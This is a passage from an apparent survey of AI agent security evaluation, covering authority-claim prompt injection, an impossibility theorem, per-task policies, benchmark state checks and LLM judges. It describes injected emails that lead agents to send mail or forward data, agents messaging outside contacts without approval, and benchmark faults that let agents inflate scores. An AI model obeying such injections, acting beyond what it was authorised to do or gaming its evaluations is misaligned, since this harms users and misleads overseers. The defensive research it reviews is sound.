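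The researchers first ran two classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on the emails alone. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen authority-asserting email a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen neutral one. Prompt Guard scored 0.43, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

These scores show that the two classifiers do not react to claims of authority. The instructions for writing the emails banned typical injection phrases and required both versions to mention the assistant, which removed the cues that such classifiers learn from. A classifier trained on these pairs might separate them well, but it would still only detect that an email claims authority, and some of those claims in a real inbox are true.

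In the second test, an agent that could send mail received the emails. The user's request was either restrictive, asking only for something like a summary, or permissive, asking the agent to reply. The agent ran on either LLaMA-3.3-70B or SecAlign-70B, its injection-resistant version. The table gives the share of cases in which each agent sent an email.

| Model | Restrictive, neutral email | Restrictive, authority claim | Permissive, neutral email | Permissive, authority claim |
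|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Appropriate rate | 0% | 0% | about 100% | about 100% |

The model trained for security did much worse under the restrictive request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training targeted the wording of familiar injections, or assumed that an agent should never act on outside content, an assumption that conflicts with a system prompt that sometimes permits it.

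The false claim made little difference, adding 4.2 percentage points to the rate of unwanted emails for the base model and 3.1 for SecAlign. Most of the unwanted emails were sent without a false claim. The system prompt may be partly responsible, since it instructed the agent to send mail without asking whenever appropriate, and listed common communication norms among the reasons sending could be appropriate. An agent could reasonably conclude that acknowledging a contract is ordinary courtesy, so a target of 0% is strict.

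Newer models also do better on these emails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent mail in under 1% of 150 sampled restrictive cases, but in 96.7% of them when an attacker adapted the false context to the agent.

SecAlign's training did not fail in every test. On about 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier public contest, neither SecAlign nor the base model sent anything. The models were also asked to warn about suspicious content. The base model flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%, which makes SecAlign worse for users who want to know about attacks.

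Two further experiments involved no deception. In the first, a user let the agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, who then asked for something outside that scope. Three newer models complied in 29.9% to 36.2% of cases. The rates fell to between 7.0% and 24.5% when earlier legitimate requests from the colleague in the same conversation made the scope clearer.

The other experiment combined two requests in one email thread. The user had authorised an internal task, such as updating a tracker, but not a message to an outside contact. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Once the user said that external messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate dropped to 12% and the other two never sent one. Much of the problem came from unstated norms. Dana can fix some of it by stating the norm in one sentence, but she has to think of it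 in advance.

### The impossibility argument

In the restrictive cases, the user's request gave the agent enough information to decide correctly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's impossibility argument concerns cases where the agent cannot access the deciding fact. An appendix to their paper states the argument formally, and the refund example illustrates each premise.

**The agent can verify only some claims.** Let $w$ be the true state of the world and $V$ the checks available to the agent. After running them, the agent observes

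$$O_V(w) = (z_V(w), u_V(w))$$

where $z_V(w)$ is the verified evidence and $u_V(w)$ is everything else. The observation includes the agent's history, memory and tool results. For the refund, $z$ might establish that the email came from the colleague's account and that the trip took place. The sentence about the department head belongs to $u$.

**Two situations can look identical while the action is right in only one.** In state $w^+$, the department head approved the refund over the phone. In state $w^-$, the colleague, or someone using the colleague's account, invented the approval. Write $ok(w, a) = 1$ if action $a$ is appropriate in state $w$, and 0 if not. Then

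$$ok(w^+, a) = 1, \qquad ok(w^-, a) = 0, \qquad O_V(w^+) = O_V(w^-)$$

The attacker must also be able to bring about $w^-$ by changing only what an attacker controls, such as the text of the email.

**A policy assigns the same action probabilities to identical observations.** A policy $\pi_V(o, a)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ after observing $o$. Since both states produce the same $o$, the agent pays with the same probability $p$ in both.

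The conclusion takes one line. The agent errs in $w^-$ if it pays and in $w^+$ if it doesn't, so the two error probabilities are

$$\pi_V(O_V(w^-), a) + \bigl[1 - \pi_V(O_V(w^+), a)\bigr] = p + (1 - p) = 1$$

At least one of them is therefore 50% or more. A policy that never acts at random gets one of the two cases wrong every time.

"Policy" here includes both written rules and language models of any ability, because the proof uses only the fact that the model decides from what it observes. A more capable model might notice a clue that a weaker one misses, but there is no clue to find if the observations are the same.

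In the second part of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's informal version of the argument, the attacker distorts the agent's judgement of what is legitimate without changing the parameters. Their example is an email that asks for a meeting to be confirmed because an important client has been waiting since Monday. The same proof covers this case, since the agent also cannot check whether a client is waiting.

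The theorem adds two error rates without weighting them by how often each situation occurs or what each mistake costs. Suppose paying a false refund loses $500, while holding up a true one wastes $5 of somebody's time. Refusing is then cheaper on average if more than about 1% of such emails are false. Dana's assistant can therefore have a sensible refund policy, though not a perfect one.

The theorem's main limit, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state, is that it is conditional. If a pair of indistinguishable states exists, no policy can avoid both errors, but the theorem does not prove that every deployment has such a pair. Whether one does depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies, and the theorem takes the norm as given. The researchers expect such pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision, because attackers can invent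 any context while each check covers only some claims. This forecast is plausible, but the "always" in their title depends on it rather than on the proof.

The obstacle in this result is missing evidence. A later section covers the limits on monitors that see a single run, which have a different cause.

### Signed approvals and user confirmation

The theorem applies only when the two states produce identical observations, so a check that tells them apart removes the problem for that pair. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention cryptographically proving who sent a message, consulting the user, and checking claims against outside records.

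The department head could sign each approval digitally with a secret key, and the assistant would check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key could not produce a valid signature. Each approval would have to name the amount, the payee and the trip, or a colleague could reuse an old one. The assistant would also have to accept only signed approvals. If the head sometimes approves refunds over the phone, an unsigned request may still be true or false, and the assistant again cannot tell which.

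Signatures suit decisions that an organisation already makes formally, but people don't sign everyday claims, such as that a client has been waiting since Monday. A signature also proves only who approved something, so it doesn't help if the colleague lied to the department head.

Asking Dana covers more cases, because she can phone the department head, but she may just click "yes". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

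The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the figures to support replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier. Still, the figures are some evidence that asking a routine question may achieve little. If Dana wrongly refused 3% of true refunds and, like the testers, let through 86.4% of bad ones, her two error rates would total about 89%, compared with 100% for an agent that decided without asking her.

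Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because the danger was visible in the command itself, whereas nobody can tell from the refund email whether the approval is real. Users also reject 39% of the plans the programming agent presents for approval, so they do seem to examine some questions. An assistant that asked Dana only about unusual or expensive actions would probably get better answers than one that asked about everything.

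### Policies written for each task

Better checks help the agent tell situations apart. Designers can also reduce the number of actions that an outsider's claim could trigger. If Dana has asked for a summary of her mail, her assistant has no reason to pay a refund, whether or not a sender's claim to one is true.

Hagverdiyev wrote such limits by hand. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) have a language model write them. Their system, Conseca, gives the model the user's request, descriptions of the tools and trusted context, such as the user's name, email addresses and the names of folders. It never shows the model the contents of emails or files, so an injection there cannot change the policy.

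The resulting policy states whether the agent may use each tool, what the arguments must look like, and why. An ordinary program then checks every call the agent proposes. If it denies a call, it returns the reason so that the agent can try something else. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the model wrote a policy that let the agent send mail only from the user, only to addresses at the company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. The policy banned deleting mail but placed no limit on the body of a message, so an injection could still have made the agent send a colleague something confidential.

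Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca with an agent on a Linux computer, using 20 tasks of their own. Each figure is the average number of tasks completed over five trials.

| Policy | Tasks completed | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 | No |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 of 20 | No |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 of 20 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 | Yes |

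The security test used a planted email that asked for all messages about urgent security flaws to be forwarded to a certain address. Without a policy, the agent forwarded those messages even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca denied forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

Tsai and Bagdasarian call these results preliminary. They are based on one planted email, and the strict fixed policy was bound to score zero because every task required some change. The results do establish that a generated policy can permit an action for one request and forbid it for another, while the agent completes about as many tasks as it does under a loose fixed policy.

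The guarantee that no tool call falls outside the policy depends on several assumptions. The request must come from the user, the developer must have connected the system correctly, and the trusted context must be free of attackers' text. This last condition can be hard to meet, since even an email address can be long enough to hold an instruction. The policy must also be right, so the model that writes it has to understand what the user wants. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that this assumption weakens the whole guarantee. It adds that Conseca checks each action separately, so a hijacked agent could reach a harmful goal through steps that each look harmless. Tsai and Bagdasarian had noted this second problem themselves, using the example of an agent that floods an inbox by sending emails that would each be acceptable alone.

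Google has since built Conseca into Gemini CLI, its command-line agent. *Gemini CLI settings (`/settings` command)* lists it as an option that is off by default.

In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, including Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2026), a policy can depend on what the agent has already done and seen. If a user asks to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy can require the agent to read the list of transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list.

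Sapien's evaluation assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and tested whether the policy still left any route to the attacker's goal. Across four models, Sapien blocked 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks based on AgentDojo, while a simple list of permitted tools, also generated for each task, blocked 82.7% to 86.8%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks where the attacks misuse tools that the task itself needs, Sapien blocked 64.6% and the list 32.4%. Conseca restricts arguments as well as tools, so Sapien's advantage over it is probably smaller than its advantage over the list.

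Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an agent with no policy. It was also slower, averaging 66 to 144 seconds per task, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without a policy.

More than 80% of the attacks that remained possible on each benchmark depended on the meaning of text. In most of these, the harm lay in text that the agent wrote, which a simple program cannot judge. In others, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document that an attacker could edit. Sapien handles such requests by writing part of the policy after the agent has read the document, so anyone who can edit the document can influence the policy. Tiffany and colleagues defend this design by arguing that the user has delegated the task to the document, as if its text had been part of the request.

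Dana's refund has the same problem. A policy could require the payment to match the amount in the email and go to the colleague's usual account, which would stop a stranger from diverting the money. But it could not check that the department head had approved the refund without a trustworthy record, which would not exist if the head gave approval by phone.

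## Checking outcomes with programs

Conseca and Sapien use a program to decide whether an action may go ahead. Most benchmarks run a program afterwards to decide whether the agent finished its task and whether the attacker got what they wanted. In both cases someone has to specify the right answer, and software testers have long known that this can be the hardest part of a test.

### The test oracle problem

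Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, use a function that reports whether a year is a leap year to show why it is difficult to check a program's output. Running the function on 1900 is easy, but to tell whether an answer of "false" is correct, the tester needs to know that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. For most real programs, the right answers aren't known in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work.

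A test oracle is a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Unlike the oracles in Siu and colleagues' framework, a test oracle is a real procedure that may be wrong or give no answer. Siu and colleagues' oracles correspond to what Barr and colleagues call the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but which nobody has except in trivial cases.

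Write $D(a)$ if the test oracle accepts a run $a$, and $G(a)$ if the run really is acceptable. The test oracle is sound if it accepts only acceptable runs, and complete if it accepts all of them:

$$\text{sound: } D(a) \Rightarrow G(a) \qquad\qquad \text{complete: } G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$$

A check is unsound if it can pass a run in which Dana's assistant leaked the budget, and incomplete if it can fail a run in which the assistant did nothing wrong. In general, no test oracle can be both sound and complete, so whoever writes a check has to decide which error matters more.

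Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to when defending a verdict, such as a written specification, a second program that does the same job, or a person's judgement. They reviewed 83 studies of test oracles that involve language models, and just over half of those studies reached verdicts without a specification. Verdicts in an agent benchmark are usually based on the benchmark author's written description of the violation, which other people may disagree with. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume a single correct oracle for a system, since different engineers or users may expect different behaviour.

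### How a state check works

A state check uses tool calls and the environment's state to determine whether a violation occurred. For example, a benchmark author could use one to check whether the stranger who emailed Dana obtained the project budget.

1. The benchmark creates a simulated mailbox that contains the stranger's email, and saves a copy of its state, $E_{pre}$.
2. The agent works on Dana's request. Each call to the mail tool changes the simulated mailbox, and no real message goes out.
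3. When the run ends, the program saves the new state, $E_{post}$, and lists the messages in the sent folder that were not there before.
4. If one of them went to the stranger's address and contains the budget, the program records a successful attack.

In symbols, the attack succeeded if

$$\exists\, m \in Sent(E_{post}) \setminus Sent(E_{pre}):\; to(m) = \text{stranger} \,\wedge\, \text{budget} \in content(m)$$

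For a payment, the program compares the lists of transactions instead and looks for a new payment to the attacker's account. A separate function checks whether the agent did what Dana asked. *AgentDojo* works this way, with one function for the user's task and another for the attacker's goal. Each function receives the agent's final answer and the environment's state before and after the run.

A program always gives the same verdict on the same pair of states, though the agent may behave differently on another run. Anyone can rerun the check or read its code. The check is also hard to manipulate with injected text, because it searches for an address and a piece of text and does not follow instructions in the states it checks. AgentDojo avoids using a language model as the evaluator partly because an injection that hijacked the agent might hijack the evaluator too.

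*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes another use of these functions. AgentDojo can give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't forward the budget even when Dana asks, its failure to forward it to the stranger is weak evidence that it resists attacks.

### What a state check misses

The program compares two mailboxes but cannot determine the cause of any difference. Suppose one agent ignores the stranger, while another tries to obey but mistypes the address. The check records no attack in either case, although the second agent would probably leak the budget in another run. A benchmark author could also count attempts, which show how often the attacker takes control, but completed attacks are the better measure of harm.

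Counting attempts, by contrast, can overstate how often attacks succeed. Agent Security Bench, another benchmark for injection attacks, treats any call to one of the attacker's tools as a success. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that removes suspicious text from tool results. It cut the attack success rate on this benchmark from 68.75% to 16.33%. They attribute the remaining successes to attacker tools that do nothing harmful. That explanation favours their own filter, but a rule that ignores what a tool does is bound to count some harmless calls as successful attacks.

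A check also covers only the harm its author thought of. The formula above doesn't catch an agent that pastes the budget into a calendar invitation for the stranger. The author could instead require the final state to match a reference exactly, so that any unexpected change counts as a failure. This would catch the invitation, but it would also fail an agent that saved a harmless draft.

The final state also does not show whether the action was legitimate. On Dana's real drive, AgentDojo's check would flag the deletion of file 13 even if she had asked for it.

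### Tools that don't do what they report

State checks rely on simulated tools to record the agent's actions correctly. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether the tools in four benchmarks do this. For each tool they wrote a contract, a file that turns the tool's description into conditions a program can check. The program started a fresh environment, saved its state, called the tool, saved the state again and compared the change with the contract. The researchers then read the source code to confirm each violation.

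AgentDojo has 25 tools that change the environment, and at least five of them don't match their descriptions. According to its description, the tool for cancelling a calendar event removes the event from view, but it only changes a status field, and both tools for listing events still return the event. The car rental tool leaves the end time out of the booking but includes it in the confirmation. Another tool can make a scheduled payment recurring but can't change it back, though it reports an update in both cases. The chat service's invitation tool ignores the email address it receives, and the tool for editing a user's details ignores some valid changes.

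Suppose Dana's assistant cancels Thursday's lunch in this environment, then checks the calendar and finds the lunch still there. If the assistant then tries something more drastic, the benchmark is partly measuring its reaction to a bug. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not attribute any published score to these defects, and none of AgentDojo's travel tasks uses the car rental tool.

The count of five faulty tools in AgentDojo is a lower bound, because the checking program misses many defects. When the researchers planted defects in real tools, the program caught 11 of the 44 for which it returned a usable result. In most of the misses, the contract covered the defect but no test call exposed it. The program also raised false alarms on two of five harmless cases designed to look like defects. Four of AgentDojo's five faulty tools were known in advance, so this method is better at confirming defects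 than at discovering them.

The audit's most serious case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated patient records. When an agent tries to change a record, the tool replies that the request has "executed successfully", although no code carries it out. This simplification is explained in the benchmark's paper, but not to the agent. The grader accepts the tool's reply as evidence that the write took place, and does not read the record back in any of the 150 tasks that require a write. The published success rates on these tasks, from 0% to 71.33%, therefore measure a useful skill, composing the right request, but not whether the record changed.

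*TinyMonOS* (2026), a report on an operating system that AI wrote, gives a smaller example of a check that depends on the thing it checks. A test kept passing despite a faulty multiplication instruction because it used the same wrong formula to write values and to read them back.

A faulty tool can even make a benchmark pass runs that it should fail. In tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service, a phone line must be active before a customer can buy more data, but the code that enforces this rule was disabled. Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed 1,120 runs in which the agent suspends a line, buys data for it and then reactivates it. The benchmark gave every run full marks. After the researchers repaired the tool, the benchmark failed them all. They chose these runs to expose the defect, and none of the ten reference solutions they replayed triggered any of the defects under study. The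 experiment therefore shows that the benchmark can give full marks to runs that break its own rules, but not that it often does.

### Correct work marked as failure

Even with working tools, a check may accept only one version of the right answer. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In these runs, agents operated websites or desktop programs through the screen.

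Two language models labelled every run from its recorded reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs, the 74 on which the models had disagreed and 30 on which they had agreed, without seeing the models' labels. The table gives the final labels.

| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Agent really failed | Check rejected correct work | Task was broken | Unclear |
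|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The checks were at fault in 16 runs and the tasks in seven, so 15.3% of the recorded failures were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the benchmark marked the run as a failure. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a related problem in AgentDojo, where an injection can overwrite content that the user's task needs, so the agent cannot finish the task even if it resists the attack.

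The 15.3% figure depends on who labels the runs. On the 104 runs that all four labellers reviewed, the share of verdicts they considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for one of the models to 20.2% for one group of people. The samples are also too small to rank the benchmarks.

Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they cannot say how often a benchmark passes a run it should have failed. They also studied checks on ordinary tasks, where a rigid check makes agents look less capable than they are. A rigid security check makes agents look safer than they are. For example, if it detects only one way of leaking the budget, it passes an agent that leaks it another way. How often this happens in security benchmarks is unknown.

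### Faults that let the agent influence its score

A state check is hard to talk round only if the agent can't alter the check or the evidence it uses. Anderson made the same demand of a reference monitor, which must resist tampering. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reviewed reported cases of agents that scored well without doing the task, and sorted the underlying design faults into eight classes:

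- The agent and the evaluator share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the evaluation.
- The agent can reach the reference answers.
- The evaluator runs code or processes data that the agent controls.
- An LLM judge receives the agent's output without protection against instructions inside it.
- The check looks for particular words, which an answer can contain without being right.
- The scoring logic has gaps, so that satisfying an easier condition earns full marks.
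- The evaluator trusts results that the agent could have influenced.
- The agent has permissions the task doesn't require, such as unrestricted internet access.

Wang and colleagues used BenchJack, an automated auditor built on this list, to find 219 faults in ten popular agent benchmarks. The faults vary in severity, and some matter only in combination with others. For example, unneeded internet access may do no harm unless the answers are online. The count therefore doesn't indicate how many published scores are wrong.

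### Does the specification mean what people mean?

Calling a checker "validated" can mean that it implements its specification correctly or that the specification matches what people would call a violation. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, as Zhu (2026) acknowledges in *SwarmSafe-Delta* about a benchmark for teams of agents.

Each task in the benchmark comes in two versions that differ in a single fact, such as whether someone has approved a payment. The agent can check the requirement before acting, act at once, or do nothing. The program replays the same choice in both versions. In the payment example, acting at once is a violation only in the version without approval. This design addresses one weakness of ordinary state checks by including in the state the context that makes an action legitimate. It works only for facts that the benchmark's author has recorded in the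 state.

To test the implementation, Zhu compared it with a second, separately written evaluator. The two agreed in all 1,200 cases, drawn from 200 pairs of tasks, and the checker also rejected all 2,000 records that Zhu had altered. These results are good evidence that the program applies its rules correctly.

But both evaluators worked from "the same authored specifications", so a mistake in the rules would have produced the same wrong verdict in each. Nobody other than the author assessed whether the scenarios were realistic or the labels right. The benchmark's main result therefore counts breaches of Zhu's written rules. In teams of four, the acting agent broke them in 21.4% of cases when it received the other agents' recommendation, and in 1.0% when it did not. Most people would probably agree that paying without a required approval is a violation, but they might agree less about the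 unwritten norms that govern Dana's email.

### Design rules for checks

The audits support several practical rules. Bellibatlu and colleagues advise maintainers to grade changes by checking the stored state, not a tool's report of success. They also recommend auditing the tools along with the tasks, and disclosing any deliberate simplification where the agent can read it. For instance, maintainers may build an email tool that doesn't actually send email, as long as they disclose this in the tool's description.

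Dong and colleagues recommend running a sample of tasks before release to confirm that an agent can complete them, and giving tasks, environments and checks a common version number. AgentDojo shows why version numbers are needed, since two scores "on AgentDojo" may come from different tests. A modified copy, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, fixes bugs in the original and drops some poor tasks, and most of the fixes have since been added to the original.

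A check should accept every solution that the task statement allows and enforce every limit it sets. Dong and colleagues suggest testing the check on both right and wrong solutions and publishing how often it rejects correct work. For a security check, the developer would need to list several ways of reaching the attacker's goal and confirm that the check catches each one. Reporting attempts separately from completed attacks would avoid counting an agent as resistant when it tried to carry out the attack but failed because it mistyped an address.

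Wang and colleagues turned their eight classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions, which includes trial attacks on the benchmark before release. Publishing full records of each run lets others find the remaining errors. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots, one of their models found 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

None of these steps shows that the rules are right. Checking the rules requires people who did not write the specification to label a sample of runs without seeing the program's results. The check or its specification may need correcting if their labels differ from those results. If the labelers disagree with each other, the definition of a violation is not yet clear enough to program.

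## Language models as judges of unsafe actions

Suppose Dana's assistant ends its summary of Project A with "Tom has been on sick leave since Monday, so testing is late." The message goes to the right manager through the right tool, and it contains no secret that a benchmark author would think to list. Whether Tom's illness belongs in the summary depends on what Dana meant by "where Project A stands", what the manager already knows and what Tom would expect. A program that compares two mailboxes can't determine that, so someone has to read the message.

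Because there are thousands of runs to read, researchers usually use an LLM judge, a language model that reads a trajectory and decides whether it was safe. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which programs check for violations that show up directly in tool arguments, results or changes to the environment, and a judge checks for those that depend on what the request or the action means. The judge is then a rough substitute for the alignment oracles of Siu and colleagues, and its mistakes affect every rate the benchmark reports.

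### What a judge needs to see

A judge of Dana's run would typically receive her request, the tool calls with their arguments and results, and a rubric (a written description of what counts as a violation). The judge returns a verdict in a fixed format, often with a reason.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured how much each kind of evidence helps. The study started from 193 correct trajectories on MedAgentBench, the benchmark of simulated patient records, and made 416 faulty copies. Each copy contained one error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a missing laboratory check. Six judges with openly available weights then rated originals and copies separately. The main measure is paired discrimination:

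$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty copy}) - \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{correct original})$$

A judge that flags everything catches every error but scores zero, because it flags the originals too. These are the results when the judges had instructions to examine each step:

| Evidence shown to the judge | Δ, error leaves the final answer unchanged | Δ, error changes the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
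|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same plus the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The zero in the first row was unavoidable for errors that leave the answer unchanged, because the judge receives the same text for the original and the copy and so flags both with the same probability. Similarly, an agent that can't check an approval must treat true and false refund requests alike. Giving the judge more evidence helps, but using a better model would not. Including the agent's own reasoning didn't help overall and made judges worse at noticing misreported values, perhaps because the agent states the wrong value confidently there.

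Ghafouri inserted the errors and so knows where each one is without asking anyone. The drawback is that every faulty run contains a single, clear-cut mistake, which is easier to judge than a case like Tom's sick leave.

### Comparing judges with people

For such cases researchers compare the judge's verdicts with human labels. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 1,072 generated scenarios in which a simulated user pushes the agent towards an unsafe action, such as closing a building permit while a fire inspection is pending. GPT-5.4 judged the runs and labelled an average of 47.1% unsafe. The paper calls this share the "attack success rate", a looser use of the term than usual.

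To validate the judge, four annotators working in two pairs labelled 160 trajectories without seeing the judge's verdicts. Both members of a pair labelled each trajectory, and they agreed on 128 (80%). The judge matched the agreed label on 109 of those 128 (85.2%).

The 85.2% figure excludes the 32 trajectories on which the annotators disagreed, which are probably the hardest. Across all 160 trajectories, the judge agreed with both annotators in 68% of cases and with neither in 12%. In the other 20%, the annotators disagreed with each other, so any answer from the judge would have matched one of them. If we count each annotator's label separately, the judge agreed with 78.1% of the labels, which is about how often two annotators agreed with each other.

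*ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer match between an LLM judge and human labels. Its framework tests agents that operate a computer, and it uses Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The paper calls this judge an oracle, but it can be wrong. On 200 trajectories that a person had labelled without seeing its verdicts, the judge raised five false alarms and missed two of 50 violations, giving a precision of 90.6%, a recall of 96.0% and an F1 score of 93.2%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, so it is low if either is low.

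Ma and colleagues' judge had a narrower question to answer than the annotators in Jia and colleagues' study. It decided whether one named risk had occurred, using a rubric that defined the risk through observable actions, while the annotators had to decide whether the agent had respected its authority and safety boundaries throughout. Ma and colleagues compare the judge with a single set of human labels, so it is unknown how often a second annotator would have disagreed with the first.

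*JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) compared five judges on 5,219 trajectories from four existing collections. Four of the judges write out an explanation, while the fifth, JEV, only answers fixed questions, such as how risky the run was on a scale from 1 to 5. JEV had the best average F1, 77.8%, followed by GLM-5.2 with 74.1%. GLM-5.2 had higher precision than JEV (91.9% against 77.1%) but lower recall (64.1% against 79.2%).

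These averages combine very different results across collections. GLM caught 88.2% of unsafe runs in R-Judge, a set of short interactions, but only 31.2% in MCPHunt, where the violation is data crossing from one service to another. Wang and Gao had revised the labels of MCPHunt and one other collection, so part of the result depends on their view of what is unsafe. Even so, a judge's accuracy on one kind of violation is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports a similar split among coding agents. Its judges agreed well with people on concrete matters, such as which files an agent had read, but less well on whether the agent had followed its instructions over a long log.

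Some judges also fail to return a valid verdict. On one collection of 500 trajectories, DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned valid verdicts for only 151, of which 98.7% were correct.

### When annotators disagree

In Jia and colleagues' sample, the rate of unsafe runs is 20 percentage points higher when a run counts as unsafe if at least one annotator labels it so than when both must. A judge could produce any rate in that range without making a demonstrable mistake.

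Some disagreements between annotators and the judge come from careless errors or missing information. Jia and colleagues' annotators saw a short description of the safety boundary, while the judge also had the simulation's internal state and the scenario's full criteria. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which checks whether agents completed their tasks, avoids this problem by giving three experts exactly the material its judge receives.

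Other disagreements remain even when everyone has the same facts. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an ambiguous item or criterion can have several correct ratings, and that forcing each item into one "gold" label can distort the comparison between judge and people. A majority vote among three raters has this effect because it counts a two-to-one label the same as a unanimous one. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that, on software-engineering tasks, such pooled labels often make judges appear to match or surpass human raters when those raters disagree with each other.

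In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), three annotators scored the same conversations. On some measures, such as how many turns an agent took to recover from a mistake, their scores varied too much to calibrate a judge against. The paper recommends rewriting the annotators' rubric for those measures.

Even a better rubric has to be written by someone with the authority to set its rules. If two annotators disagree about Tom's sick leave, hiring ten more would show which view is more common among annotators, but not what Dana had authorised or what counts as private at Tom's workplace. When annotators disagree for this reason, publishing the share who called each run unsafe is more informative than publishing a single label.

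### An audit of 855 responses

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an assistant becomes less safe as its memory fills with ordinary, harmless work. For instance, an assistant that has handled many patients' emails might put one patient's details into a reply to another.

To separate the effect of memory from changes in the incoming email, Al-Tawaha and colleagues built up the memory from the first 200 messages, the first 400 and so on, and tested each version with the same 40 emails. They also ran every test without memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced if the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the response with memory unsafe and the one without it safe, and the unsafe content could have come from memory. On simulated medical and university mail, the rate of these violations generally rose with the amount stored, reaching 30%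 to 50% for designs that search widely through old material. It stayed roughly flat for a design that keeps only recent messages.

To check the judge, they compared its verdicts with human labels for 855 pairs of responses, one with memory and one without:

| | Responses with memory | Responses without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the human label | 177 (20.7%) | 83 (9.7%) |
| Flagged by the judge | 287 (33.6%) | 114 (13.3%) |
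| Correct flags | 175 | 79 |
| False alarms | 112 | 35 |
| Missed | 2 | 4 |

In one false alarm, a student named Michael Johnson asked the university registrar about his spring graduation. The assistant retrieved an earlier check of his record from its memory and used it to confirm his conditional approval and describe his midterm performance. The judge called this a breach of confidentiality, but the human annotator called it safe because registrars routinely tell students about their own records.

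In the terms of contextual integrity, the judge recognised the type of information but missed that the recipient was also its subject. A mix-up was plausible, since the simulated university also has a Michelle Johnston, included to make assistants more likely to confuse people. A judge has to keep track of identities to tell the two situations apart, and this one often failed to. In other cases it reported leaks that did not exist. For example, it flagged one response as revealing facts about a patient named Thomas Davis, whom the response never mentioned.

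Nearly half of the 159 disagreements in the audit arose because the judge treated standard office work as a violation. The errors also depended heavily on the setting. The judge raised 58 false alarms among 252 university responses with memory, but two among 186 responses based on real email from the energy company Enron.

### Filtering and measuring

This judge is a very good filter. A person who reviewed only the 287 responses it flagged would read a third of the material and find 175 of the 177 unsafe responses, but would spend some time on the 112 false alarms.

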